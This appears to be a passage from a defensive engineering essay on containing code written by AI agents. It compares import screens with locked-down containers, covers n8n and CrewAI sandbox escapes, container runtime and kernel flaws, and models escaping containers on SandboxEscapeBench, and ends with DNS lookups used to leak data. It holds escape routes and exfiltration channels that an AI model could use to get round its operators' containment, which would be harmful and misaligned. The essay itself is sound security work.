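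The main drawback of a small language is that it excludes some programs. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, recommends that code written by a smolagents agent do little more than call tools and other agents, apply logic, calculate and handle text. It advises against extending the list of permitted imports. If an agent needs a database or the internet, a developer should instead write a tool for that purpose, with its own restrictions.

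This moves part of the work from the model to the developer. That suits DrugClaw, whose programs all do similar work, but a general agent for data analysis would need many more tools. Each tool adds trusted code that an attacker can try to misuse. Nobody seems to have measured how many useful programs an agent can no longer write as its language gets smaller. Developers could use that figure to judge whether the approach suits a given task.

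There is also little evidence on how well small languages resist attack. The smolagents executor has had plenty of scrutiny. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents*, a page on a site that collects vulnerability reports, lists two reports of escapes from it dated July 30, 2025, both marked as duplicates. CVE-2025-5120 had become public three days earlier, so the people who filed them may have been following up on that news. There seems to be no comparable public test of DrugClaw's language or of any equally small one, so the absence of known escapes may only mean that few people have looked for them.

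A fair test would give attackers the screen's source code, as Tav did when he challenged Python's core developers. It should also give them several attempts and the resulting error messages, since a model following an attacker's instructions could use those messages to learn which check to avoid.

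## What does the screen add once the container is there?

A locked-down container already blocks most of what an import screen is meant to prevent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, that rely on the container as their primary safety mechanism. Adding a screen to such a container gives developers faster and clearer rejections of mistakes, but little extra protection against an attacker.

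### Which layer stops which harm

The table assumes the strict Docker command shown earlier, with its timer, and a screen with a short allowlist.

| Harm | Import screen | Locked-down container |
|---|---|---|
| A program requests a web page by mistake | Rejects the program before it runs | The connection fails |
| A loop never ends | Misses it, unless the screen bans that kind of loop | The timer stops it |
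| A list grows until memory runs out | Misses it | The memory limit stops it |
| A program deletes the wrong file | Rejects the usual modules, but may miss file functions in permitted libraries | Protects everything except the scratch area and writable mounted folders |
| A program trains a network when the task forbids training | Can flag signs of it | Misses it |
| An attacker targets the host's kernel | Stops only code that its checks recognise | Limits the available system calls, but shares the kernel |

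The container handles the first four harms at least as well as the screen does. Only the screen can detect forbidden training, which breaks the rules of a task but doesn't endanger the host.

Neither layer reliably stops an attack on the kernel. A short import allowlist may still help, because Python programs usually reach unusual kernel features through modules such as `socket` and `ctypes`, which the screen would reject. But an attacker who can exploit a kernel flaw can probably also get past a Python screen, given how often people have bypassed the ones in PraisonAI and smolagents. The screen is more likely to stop someone who copies a published kernel exploit without knowing how to adapt it.

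### Early rejection, readable reasons and a record

A screen saves little time just by avoiding container starts. Suppose it takes 2 milliseconds per program (an invented figure). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a design in which a cold container start takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, so the screen saves time overall only if it rejects more than about 0.4% to 1% of programs. A pool of ready containers cuts the start to 50 milliseconds. The screen would then have to reject more than 4% of programs, and DrugClaw's checks reject fewer than 1%.

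The screen is more useful for programs that run a long time. If one program in 500 wasted ten minutes before a blocked upload, as in the earlier example, catching it early would save an average of 1.2 seconds per program, 600 times as long as the check takes. A system that runs only short calculations would save almost no time.

A screen also gives the model a readable reason for the rejection, but a sandbox can do this too. E2B offers a tool for agents that returns any error as structured data, so the model can correct its code and run it again in the same sandbox. A developer could also have the supervisor replace "Network is unreachable" with a message that the sandbox has no network and that retrying won't help. The model would then get nearly the same information as a screen provides, but only after the program had started.

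An import screen makes blocked attempts easy to record, because each rejection identifies the program, line and module. A failed connection in an empty network namespace normally leaves no trace on the host unless the program prints the error. The operating system can log some refusals, however. For example, n8n's *Harden task runners* includes a rule for AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, that blocks and logs attempts to read files that may contain passwords or keys.

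A screen that logs only rejections keeps no record of the programs it lets through. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test of a different kind of sandbox. One of 66 commands deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, but the command reported success and the sandbox produced no denial message. Developers should therefore save every program, including those that pass the screen. The files are small, and an investigator could later search them for a bypass that nobody knew about when the programs ran.

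Of these benefits, early rejection is the only one that a container can't provide.

### How the container protects the screen

A screen inspects one piece of source code, so it can't check code that arrives later. A container blocks the main ways such code could arrive. The program can't download code without a network, and it can't alter the installed libraries when the root filesystem is read-only. If the program's own folder is also read-only, it can't change the file that the screen approved, although a process on the host still could.

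If the container has writable scratch space, a program could write a new source file there and have Python load it, and the screen would never inspect that file. By default, Docker marks scratch areas so that the kernel won't start programs stored in them. That setting doesn't stop Python from loading the file, because the kernel treats Python source as data for the interpreter to read.

Many systems need scratch space even in a locked-down container. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026), a study that audits model-written code, uses a container with no network, a read-only root and no capabilities, but allows 2 GiB of temporary storage. n8n also recommends a read-only root for the containers that run its users' code, but notes that they need a writable `/tmp`.

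A developer can keep the scratch area outside the folders Python loads modules from, and have the screen reject code that changes which folders those are. The scratch area should also be empty at the start of each run, so that one program can't leave a file for the next to load. A program that only prints a result may not need a scratch area.

The container can't stop a program from assembling new code as text in memory and passing it to `exec`, because this requires no file or connection. Only the screen's ban on `exec` addresses this, and a screen for full Python may miss some ways of reaching that function. The container still limits what the new code can do.

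These points follow from how the two layers work. There seems to be no published test of how much harder it is to bypass a screen when the program has no network access or writable storage.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Adding the screen can make damage much rarer than it would be with the container alone. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 programs contain a mistake that would damage something, the screen misses 10% of them, and the container fails to contain 2%. With the container alone, 20 programs do damage. With the screen added, 100 programs reach the container, and 2 of those do damage if the two layers fail independently.

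The failures may not be independent. Suppose a developer permits NumPy and mounts a writable folder of results. A program that overwrites the wrong file there with a NumPy function could get past both layers. In general,

P(both fail) = P(screen fails) × P(container fails, given that the screen failed).

If the container fails for 10% of the 100 programs that the screen misses, rather than 2%, 10 programs do damage instead of 2. Without the screen, 20 would do damage, so the screen still halves the damage, but multiplying the two failure rates would have given a tenfold reduction.

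An attacker can keep trying until a program passes. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt passes the screen, *n* the number of attempts, and *c* the chance that the attacker has a method that defeats the container. If the attempts are independent, the chance of harm is

(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) × c.

With the same invented rates, *s* = 10% and *c* = 2%, the result approaches the container's rate:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes the screen | Chance of harm |
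|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.30% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 1.99% |

A limit on retries therefore preserves some of the screen's value, and it may rarely affect legitimate programs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that type-checks a model-written program before the program makes any tool calls, and has the model rewrite it if the check fails. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the system needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the retry limit. Retries took up 3.4% of the running time. Type checks differ from import screens, but in both cases the model has to fix a fault that the error message identifies.

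The limit only stops an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. If the screen is open source, attackers can download it and test programs on their own machine until one passes. The first program they submit will then pass, so *s* is close to 100% from the start. If a language is so small that no bypass exists, *s* is zero and retrying doesn't help.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to compare an import screen alone, a container alone and both together. The closest is *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), which tested a guard that checks an agent's proposed tool calls. Like an import screen, the guard judges an action from its description before it runs. It combined a 131-check scanner with a language model that judged some of the doubtful cases. The sandbox in the experiment blocked network access and made the workspace read-only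 except for the task's output.

The agent attempted six tasks containing injected instructions and two harmless ones, twice in each configuration. Singh and Srinivasa looked for harm in the files and network messages the agent left behind, not in the guard's logs. They excluded runs in which the judging model gave no readable verdict.

| Configuration | Harmful runs | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
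| Neither | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Guard only | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 |

The guard missed a write that reached a protected file through an alias, while the sandbox blocked it because the kernel checks the file a name leads to. Adding the guard to the sandbox brought no visible improvement, but the sandbox alone had left no harm to prevent. Singh and Srinivasa also excluded kernel exploits and attackers who adapt to the defences, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit where the sandbox is weak.

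The sandbox made harmless programs fail by blocking the network. In a larger set of runs with a simpler guard, all 12 harmless runs that needed a connection failed in the sandbox, and all 12 local ones succeeded. A program that only computes would count as local.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that searches tool calls for suspicious text patterns. The filter blocked 43.9% of the attacks and none of the harmless calls. At that rate, an attacker with three independent attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. A syntax-tree check might do better than a text search. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the share of real attacks the filter blocks could be quite different.

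Anyone running the missing experiment should carefully define "without the screen". *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) studied a layered filter for prompt injection and found that one stage changed from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on how the experimenter switched it off. Removing an import screen also removes its error messages, which could make the agent worse at its task for reasons unrelated to security. A fair comparison would measure the effect on security separately from the effect of losing those messages.

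### The same failure in two n8n configurations

The workflow tool n8n shows how much it matters what surrounds a screen when the screen fails. Its Code node runs Python or JavaScript supplied by users, and is supposed to confine the Python with a syntax-tree check and other restrictions. The users are people with accounts, not AI agents, but the restrictions serve the same purpose as they would for agent-written code.

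According to n8n's *Set up task runners*, a program called a task runner executes this code in one of two modes. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same user account as n8n. In external mode, it runs in a separate container.

GCVE's *Sandbox escape in n8n Python task runner allows for arbitrary code execution* (January 2026) described a bypass that used text formatting and error handling, two Python features that also helped defeat PraisonAI's checks. An attacker could take over the whole n8n instance in internal mode, but in external mode the code stayed in the runner's container. JFrog, a security company, rated the flaw 8.5 and NVD rated it 9.9 because they disagreed about how difficult the attack was. Neither scored the two modes separately.

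Two more advisories followed in February. For the first, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) also reports that external mode confines the escape to the container. The fuller text in Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape* adds that a lower severity rating is more appropriate in that mode. The second flaw came from built-in Python objects that n8n had not restricted enough. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, an attacker could use it to compromise the entire host in internal mode and might reach other tasks on the same runner in external mode. A shared container therefore protects n8n better than it protects other users' tasks. Starting a new container for each program, as AutoResearchClaw does, would keep the tasks apart.

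OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026), from May, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), from June, describe two more escapes as reaching the task runner's container. Neither mentions internal mode, which has no such container, so a reader who uses that mode could underestimate the danger. At the end of June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026) reported a bypass of the syntax-tree check. The bypass scored only 5.3 and could reveal the runner's environment variables if an administrator had allowed access to them.

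That makes six advisories in less than six months. Such repeated failures are evidence against relying on the screen. The differences between the modes are also good evidence for the container. The advisories are expert judgements rather than experiments, but the reasoning is simple. Escaped code in internal mode has n8n's own rights and can read stored credentials, while in external mode it needs a further flaw to do so.

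n8n now calls internal mode "insecure by design" and has deprecated it from version 3.0. However, the settings reference, n8n's *task runners*, still lists it as the default, so an administrator has to change a setting to get the safer mode. On version 1.x, turning task runners off altogether is worse, because the code then runs inside n8n's main process.

### CrewAI's fallback to a weaker sandbox

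CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, had a tool that normally ran model-written Python in a Docker container. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code instead in SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment with a blocklist of modules.

The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (March 30, 2026) reported that this blocklist omitted `ctypes`, a module that code could use to escape the restrictions. An attacker could supply that code by prompt injection. The report lists the gap in the blocklist and the fallback as separate vulnerabilities. The fallback is the more basic fault, because without it the blocklist would never have been the only protection.

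CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. It conceded that a "silent fallback" could leave code less isolated than users expected. It planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the blocklist, make the warnings clearer, and consider an option to fail closed. But that option would have protected only users who turned it on.

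The CERT Coordination Center reports that by May 20 CrewAI had removed the tool completely, including the Docker version, and told users to run code in external sandboxes such as E2B. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting crewai-tools package* (2026) lists 1.14.0a4 as the first version with the fix for the fallback. Removing the tool was better than lengthening the blocklist, although users now have to set up a separate service.

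CrewAI's documentation page *CodeInterpreterTool* now begins with a deprecation notice, but it still describes the container as "ensuring safety regardless of its content". The same page warns that the container can access the current working directory and any sensitive files in it. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the developers did not remove the tool from another set of examples until September 4.

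### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses to run code when a protection is missing. CrewAI's tool failed open, running code even without Docker. Docker can be missing for ordinary reasons, such as an upgrade or a full disk, and users would see their programs work as usual. If the tool had stopped with an error, somebody would have restarted Docker.

The principle is much older than AI agents. Hegelich and colleagues quote Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 that in a well-designed system "the default situation is lack of access". For agent-written code, this means that a program runs only after the system has confirmed every condition for running it:

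```python
def run(source):
    reason = screen(source)
    save_record(source, reason)
    if reason is not None:
        return reason
    if not restrictions_work():
        raise RuntimeError("Sandbox unavailable. The program did not run.")
    return run_in_container(source)
```

If `screen` crashes, the error ends the function before any program starts. `restrictions_work` starts a container with the same settings and runs a short test program that tries to open a connection and write to a protected folder. Both must fail. Davidovich and colleagues ran a similar check before each attempt in their experiment. If Docker stops between the test and the real run, `run_in_container` must also raise an error. The function has no branch that runs the code outside the container.

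Developers should also test this behaviour, for instance by stopping Docker on a test machine and confirming that nothing runs. Ordinary tests won't find a silent fallback, because harmless programs still produce the right output.

A guard that fails closed, blocking an action whenever its check fails, can stop legitimate work. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, 18 proposed actions reached the judging model, and the guard blocked 12 of them because it couldn't read the model's answer. When the researchers replayed these cases, they found that the model was reaching its limit of 256 output tokens (short pieces of text) before giving a verdict. With a limit of 2,048, it gave a readable verdict every time and blocked all 18 actions. The guard's blocks therefore matched what the judge would have decided, but the guard would also have blocked a harmless action if the judge had run out of tokens.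 A system should log such failures separately from real rejections so that operators can tell a broken check from a strict one.

### What a screen costs

With a container in place, needless rejections are harder to justify, because the container would have run those programs safely. One way to reduce them is to have the screen reject only imports that are likely to fail in the container, such as modules that need a network, and allow `os`. A blocklist is adequate for this, because a program that imports a module missing from the list will just fail later, in the container. This approach gives up whatever protection a short allowlist offers against kernel exploits.

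The list also needs maintenance. In n8n, an administrator who wants to offer another Python package has to add it to both the runner's image and an allowlist in the configuration. If the two differ, the screen may reject an installed package or admit an import that then fails. Exceptions for particular subjects need care too. *MoMHa* permits `eval` and `compile` for mathematics because its programs use them to read formulas, so it relies more on the sandbox there. The paper describes a sandbox with limits on time, tokens and model calls, an almost empty environment and a temporary working folder, but it doesn't mention a network block.

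A screen meant to hold against attackers takes more work to maintain, because administrators must upgrade quickly whenever a bypass becomes known. Administrators of n8n had to install six fixes in the first half of 2026. A delay in upgrading exposed the runner's container and the tasks in it in external mode, and could expose the whole instance in internal mode.

Misplaced confidence in the screen may be the most serious problem, because it can lead a team to weaken the container or do without one. CrewAI treated its restricted interpreter as an acceptable substitute for Docker. n8n still tells readers of its hardening guide that Code node executions "are secure" before recommending external mode. Developers can reduce this risk by describing the screen to users as a check for common errors and setting the container's restrictions as if the screen did not exist.

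## Does a locked-down container hold?

A locked-down container can fail because a developer allowed too much access in its settings, because the program that starts containers has a flaw, or because the kernel has one. Strict settings prevent the first problem and often limit the harm from a flaw in the starting program. They do less against kernel flaws, because a program with no network access and nowhere to write files can still make hundreds of different system calls.

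### Settings that give access away

Developers often loosen a container's settings to get a tool working. They start it in privileged mode, let it write to a host folder, or share the host's list of processes with it. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

Some settings defeat all the other restrictions on a container, and mounting Docker's control socket is one of them. The socket is a file through which programs send requests to the Docker service, which normally runs as root. Developers mount it so that an agent can start its own containers, but the agent can then request one with no restrictions. `--network none` doesn't block the socket, because it is a file on the same machine. Mounting it read-only doesn't help either, because the kernel still lets programs send requests through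 it. Running the agent under an ordinary user account helps only if that account can't access the socket, and an agent that starts containers needs that access. The reliable fix is therefore not to mount the socket.

Other mistakes do less damage in a strict container. If a developer accidentally mounts a system folder, code running as user 1000 still can't change files that only root can write to.

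In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) ran leading models on SandboxEscapeBench, the test with planted weaknesses. They found in March that the models reliably exploited common misconfigurations and exploited some known runtime and kernel flaws, but failed at the two hardest levels. The newer Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every task at least once.

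### Flaws in the program that starts the container

To start a container, Docker calls containerd, which manages images and running containers, and containerd calls runc. While building the container, runc needs far more privileges than the program inside will have, because it creates namespaces, mounts folders and changes kernel settings. Some of this work involves files from the image. If one of those files isn't what it should be, runc may use its privileges on the wrong target.

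In November 2025, runc's maintainers announced three flaws of this kind, each with a severity score of 7.3. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that all three let an attacker write to protected files under `/proc`, a folder used to view and change the state of the Linux kernel. Some of these files control the whole host, so an attacker could escape the container completely. In CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, runc did not adequately check that certain files in the container were the ordinary devices it expected. In CVE-2025-52881, it did not adequately check that its own writes to `/proc` would reach the intended files.

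An attacker has to start a container with custom mounts to exploit any of these flaws. A Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can also define such mounts. Sarai concludes that people who don't run images from untrusted sources are safe from these attacks. So agent-written programs that run in a team's own fixed image, as at MuninAI, can't set the mounts, but a coding agent that writes and builds Dockerfiles may well be able to.

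CVE-2025-52565 affected every version of runc since 1.0.0-rc3, and the other two affected all known versions. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed all three. For hosts that couldn't upgrade at once, the value of each restriction depended on the flaw:

| Restriction | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, with `no-new-privileges` | Helps | Helps | Not among the mitigations |
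| User namespace that excludes the host's root | Helps | Helps | Not among the mitigations |
| Docker's default AppArmor profile | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Default SELinux policy | Doesn't help | Helps | Doesn't help |
| runc itself running without root | Helps | Helps | Blocks most of the unwanted writes |

The strict Docker command includes the restrictions in the first row, so it would have limited two of the three flaws. CVE-2025-52881 is harder to contain because runc writes with its own privileges, so the container user's privileges probably make little difference. An attacker can also use it to turn off AppArmor and SELinux protection for the container, and could therefore combine it with either of the other flaws. Sarai does not list dropped capabilities, seccomp, disabled networking or a read-only root filesystem as a mitigation for any of the three.

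Two other programs that do runc's job, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of a third, LXC, don't treat such bugs as security issues because they already consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure. That would include Docker's containers, which don't use a user namespace by default.

An early version of the patches, sent to vendors before the announcement, made some containers fail to start on busy machines. Sarai put the worst-case failure rate at around 3%, and the public releases fixed the problem. When a container failed this way, a tool with CrewAI's silent fallback would have run the program in its weaker sandbox, with no attacker involved.

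### Runtime flaws in 2026

The next runc flaw was much milder. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) reports that a malicious image could make runc delete a host file with one particular name, or create links with a few fixed names in a host folder. Docker users were safe because Docker places its own read-only layer over the image, but users of Podman (an alternative to Docker) and containerd were not. A user namespace usually limits the damage to folders that anyone on the host may write to.

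A flaw in containerd was far more serious. Images carry labels, which are short pieces of descriptive text, and containerd (2026) reports that the software copied these labels to the container without checking them. Another plugin could then act on a label and run a command on the host. The container's restrictions probably wouldn't help, because that command runs outside the container. The flaw is in the component that Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, uses to start containers, and a plain `docker run` doesn't use that component. For teams that can't upgrade, Docker's *CVE-2026-53488* lists running only trusted images as a workaround.

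Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-53492* describes another containerd flaw, which let people with permission to create containers restore one from a saved state and gain access to devices or host folders that Kubernetes would normally have refused. The host must have a particular device feature turned on and a matching device description. The flaw matters for agent-written code only if the agent itself can create containers in the cluster.

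Programs that train models usually need a graphics card. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds the card and its drivers when the container starts, so it is one more powerful program that has to be free of flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), which reproduces NVIDIA's record, describes a gap between checking something and using it, which could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. The same type of fault can affect an import screen. For programs that don't need the card, a team can avoid the risk by using containers without the toolkit.

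| Flaw | Software | Severity | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc | 3.3, low | Fixed in 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2026-53488 | containerd | Critical | Fixed in 2.3.2, 2.2.5, 2.1.9, 2.0.10 and 1.7.33 |
| CVE-2026-53492 | containerd | High priority for Ubuntu | Fixed in 2.3.2, 2.2.5 and 2.1.9 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator | 8.5, high | Affects versions up to 1.19.0 and 26.3.1 respectively |

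Copying results out of a container can also expose the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41568* describes a flaw in `docker cp`, the command that copies files between a container and the host. With the right timing, a malicious container could create empty files or folders anywhere on the host. Red Hat rates the impact as low, and the flaw doesn't affect containers without mounted volumes. The strict Docker command mounts a folder, so on an unpatched host its supervisor should read the program's printed output instead of using `docker cp`.

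Most of these flaws require a malicious image or permission to create containers. A team that builds its own image and fixes the mounts in advance therefore avoids much of the risk, even before it upgrades.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

A program in the strict container still uses the kernel to allocate memory, start threads and open sockets for local communication. Each of these operations runs kernel code that may have a flaw. Whether a restriction helps depends on what the attacker needs to reach that code, as four flaws from 2026 show.

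| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Does the strict Docker command stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | A type of socket that gives access to the kernel's cryptography | Only with a recent Docker Engine, and on some hosts only partly |
| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | The ability to run code as an ordinary user | No |
| CVE-2026-72018 | The capability to administer the host's network | Yes, through `--cap-drop ALL` |
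| OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531) | Permission to create a user namespace, and a particular kernel module | Yes, through Docker's default seccomp filter |

According to Docker, Copy Fail needed no privileges beyond those of a default container, so dropping capabilities didn't block it. `--network none` probably doesn't block it either, because the type of socket Copy Fail uses connects a program to the kernel rather than to a network.

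Docker needed two attempts to block access to the flaw. Version 29.4.2 of Docker Engine added a seccomp rule against that type of socket. Programs can also create sockets through an older system call, which keeps the details in memory where seccomp can't read them, so Docker blocked that call completely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and moved the main block to AppArmor and SELinux, which check the socket when the kernel creates it, whichever call the program used. On a host with neither system active, a program can still reach the flaw through the older call until the administrator updates the kernel.

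Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, explains that Ubuntu's automatic updates install a patch within 24 hours of its release, but the host keeps running the old kernel until somebody restarts it. Restarting is awkward on a machine where agents run jobs for days. Ubuntu also released a temporary measure on the day of disclosure that disabled the faulty module, at the risk of breaking programs that needed it. Four weeks later, in late May, Docker reported that Ubuntu still had no patched kernel, but Ubuntu has since released one for each affected version.

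GhostLock is harder to block than Copy Fail. Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* places it in the code that manages locks between threads, where it had been since 2011. A seccomp filter can't refuse the system call for locks altogether, because multithreaded programs depend on it. The researchers who found the flaw say it lets an attacker escape a container, and AlmaLinux's advisory adds that the attacker needs no special capabilities. There was no universal workaround. When Linuxiac reported on it, fixes were available for Debian but not for Amazon Linux or several older Ubuntu versions.

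Dropping capabilities stops some kernel attacks. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that XBOW, a company whose AI system searches for vulnerabilities, found the kernel vulnerability CVE-2026-72018. Only a program with the capability to administer the host's network can exploit it. The strict container has no capabilities, but developers often grant this one to containers that manage their own network settings. For example, AutoResearchClaw's firewall rules need it during setup.

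User namespaces can help or harm, depending on who creates them. If an administrator puts a whole container in one, root inside the container has few rights on the host. But if a program creates its own, it becomes an administrator within that namespace and can reach kernel code that is closed to ordinary users. OVSwrap, a kernel flaw that can give an attacker root, is exploited this way. Root.cz's *OVSwrap je chyba linuxového jádra umožňující získat roota skrz Open vSwitch* reports that the flaw is in the kernel module for Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch, and that a public exploit covers 800 kernel builds. The module doesn't have to be in use, because the kernel can load it on demand. Administrators who can't patch immediately can prevent it from loading.

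Docker's default filter stops a program without capabilities from creating a user namespace. Tools such as bubblewrap, which CodeAlchemy uses, often need the host to let ordinary users create user namespaces. A developer who uses such a tool should make sure that code inside the sandbox can't create another user namespace.

It is hard to say how many kernel flaws code in a strict container can still reach. Cybernews cites a count by the security company Depthfirst of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That is a far higher rate than Andronchik and Lokhmakov found, so either publication sped up sharply or the two counts used different methods. Neither count shows how many of the flaws are reachable from a container without capabilities, which is the figure a maintainer needs.

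A locked-down container is therefore a reasonable boundary for code that may be careless but isn't malicious, on a host whose owner patches and restarts it promptly. If strangers can influence the code, the argument for a separate kernel is strong. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. Virtual machines also need prompt patching. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes a flaw that let a root user in a guest read and write the host's memory on some AMD servers.

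### Testing a sandbox with harmless probes

Settings are the easiest of the three to test, because a program inside the container can check what it can do. In 2025, Rabin and colleagues built SandboxEval, a set of 51 short Python tests for this, each based on something malicious code might try. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI models. Dyff has to run code from people its operators don't know.

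Dyff already had strict settings. It ran untrusted code as an ordinary user under gVisor, blocked nearly all network traffic, limited resource use and running time, and supplied data as read-only copies.

The tests avoid doing damage. Those that look for information only read it. For changes to files, the researchers checked whether the program had permission to make the change but didn't make it. They replaced the most dangerous actions with milder ones that indicate the same risk. For example, instead of filling the disk, they tested whether the program could write to many folders, which suggests it might be able to do so. This makes the tests safe to run on a badly configured machine, but the results are indications rather than proof.

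| What the tests try | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the system, folders and files | 19 | Mostly possible, but not for other users, their processes or hardware sensors |
| Change files, folders and permissions | 17 | Write access only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All denied |
| Carry out dangerous operations | 7 | All denied |

Most of the information the program could read was harmless, such as the time zone. The environment variables were more worrying because they included keys and internal addresses, and the team reviewed whether the container needed them. Somebody had passed these values into the container, and a program can read its own environment variables without escaping, so no restriction had failed.

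Rabin and colleagues also ran tests on a research laptop with no sandbox, where all the attempts at outside communication succeeded, and so did a forced shutdown. These results help show that the tests work. SandboxEval records "denied" whenever a test doesn't produce the expected result, so a missing package could make an open sandbox look closed. Running the same test where it should succeed exposes this mistake.

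None of the 51 tests checks for flaws in runc or the kernel, so a host with a vulnerable kernel could produce the same results as Dyff. Other platforms would also need their own test run, since the results depend on each platform's settings.

### What to check after every change

After every new image, extra mount or Docker upgrade, a maintainer should start a container with exactly the settings used for real jobs and confirm from inside that:

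- the program runs as an ordinary user, has no capabilities and can't gain any;
- a seccomp filter is active;
- the root filesystem is read-only, and the program can write only to the folders intended for it;
- no route leads to another machine;
- the memory, processor and process limits have their intended values;
- Docker's control socket, passwords and keys are absent.

The following program checks most of this for the strict Docker command. It assumes the host uses cgroups version 2, as current Linux distributions generally do.

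```python
import os
import socket

status = dict(line.split(":", 1) for line in open("/proc/self/status"))

def has_route():
    with socket.socket(socket.AF_INET, socket.SOCK_DGRAM) as probe:
        try:
            probe.connect(("192.0.2.1", 9))
        except OSError:
            return False
    return True

def limit(name):
    return open("/sys/fs/cgroup/" + name).read().strip()

checks = {
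    "ordinary user": os.getuid() != 0,
    "no capabilities": int(status["CapPrm"], 16) == int(status["CapBnd"], 16) == 0,
    "no new privileges": int(status["NoNewPrivs"]) == 1,
    "seccomp filter": int(status["Seccomp"]) == 2,
    "read-only root": bool(os.statvfs("/").f_flag & os.ST_RDONLY),
    "no route out": not has_route(),
    "memory limit": limit("memory.max") == str(512 * 1024**2),
    "process limit": limit("pids.max") == "64",
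    "no Docker socket": not os.path.exists("/var/run/docker.sock"),
}
failed = [name for name, passed in checks.items() if not passed]
if failed:
    raise SystemExit("Failed: " + ", ".join(failed))
```

The program reads the kernel's records where it can, because an attempted action may fail for a reason other than the restriction being tested. User 1000 usually can't write to the root folder even when the filesystem is writable, so a failed write wouldn't show that `--read-only` works. The network check looks up a route to an address reserved for documentation, without sending anything. An empty network namespace has no such route. A second check should do the same for IPv6. If an expected file is missing, the program stops with an error, which the maintainer should also treat as a failure.

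The maintainer should also run the program in a container started from the same Python image with Docker's default settings and only the mount that supplies the program. Seven of the nine checks should fail, because the defaults provide the seccomp filter and leave out the control socket but include none of the other restrictions. If fewer fail, the checks may be faulty.

The program can't detect whether runc or the kernel has a known flaw. On the host, `docker version` lists the Docker Engine, containerd and runc versions, and `uname -r` gives the running kernel's version. The maintainer has to compare the kernel version with the distribution's list of fixes, because distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the newer version number.

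## What still gets out through permitted channels

A program in the strict Docker container can't open a connection or change a file on the host, but it can still read the data it needs and print a result for the model. Most agents also need to install packages, edit a project that a developer has open, and call services that require a key. Each of these requires an exception to the sandbox's restrictions, and an attacker who can misuse an exception doesn't need a kernel flaw.

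Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs, has had many flaws in the channels it permits. By mid-November 2026, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* security page listed 12 flaws for the year. Five involved files or sockets that the sandbox shares with the host, two involved credentials, and two involved network rules. Flaws in the guest's Linux kernel would be listed under Linux instead, so readers can't judge the microVM's own safety from this list.

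### Name lookups from a closed network

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service for building agents. Its Code Interpreter runs Python, JavaScript and shell commands in Firecracker microVMs, with a choice of three network modes. Amazon originally advertised one of them, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access", but the security company BeyondTrust (2026) showed in March that code in this mode could still look up internet domain names.

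To find the numeric address of `example.com`, a program queries a resolver in the domain name system (DNS). If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to a server chosen by the domain's owner, who can see the name and control the reply. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data in the names and send instructions back in the replies, even though the program never connects to the attacker's server. Each lookup carries very little data, but a program can make many of them.

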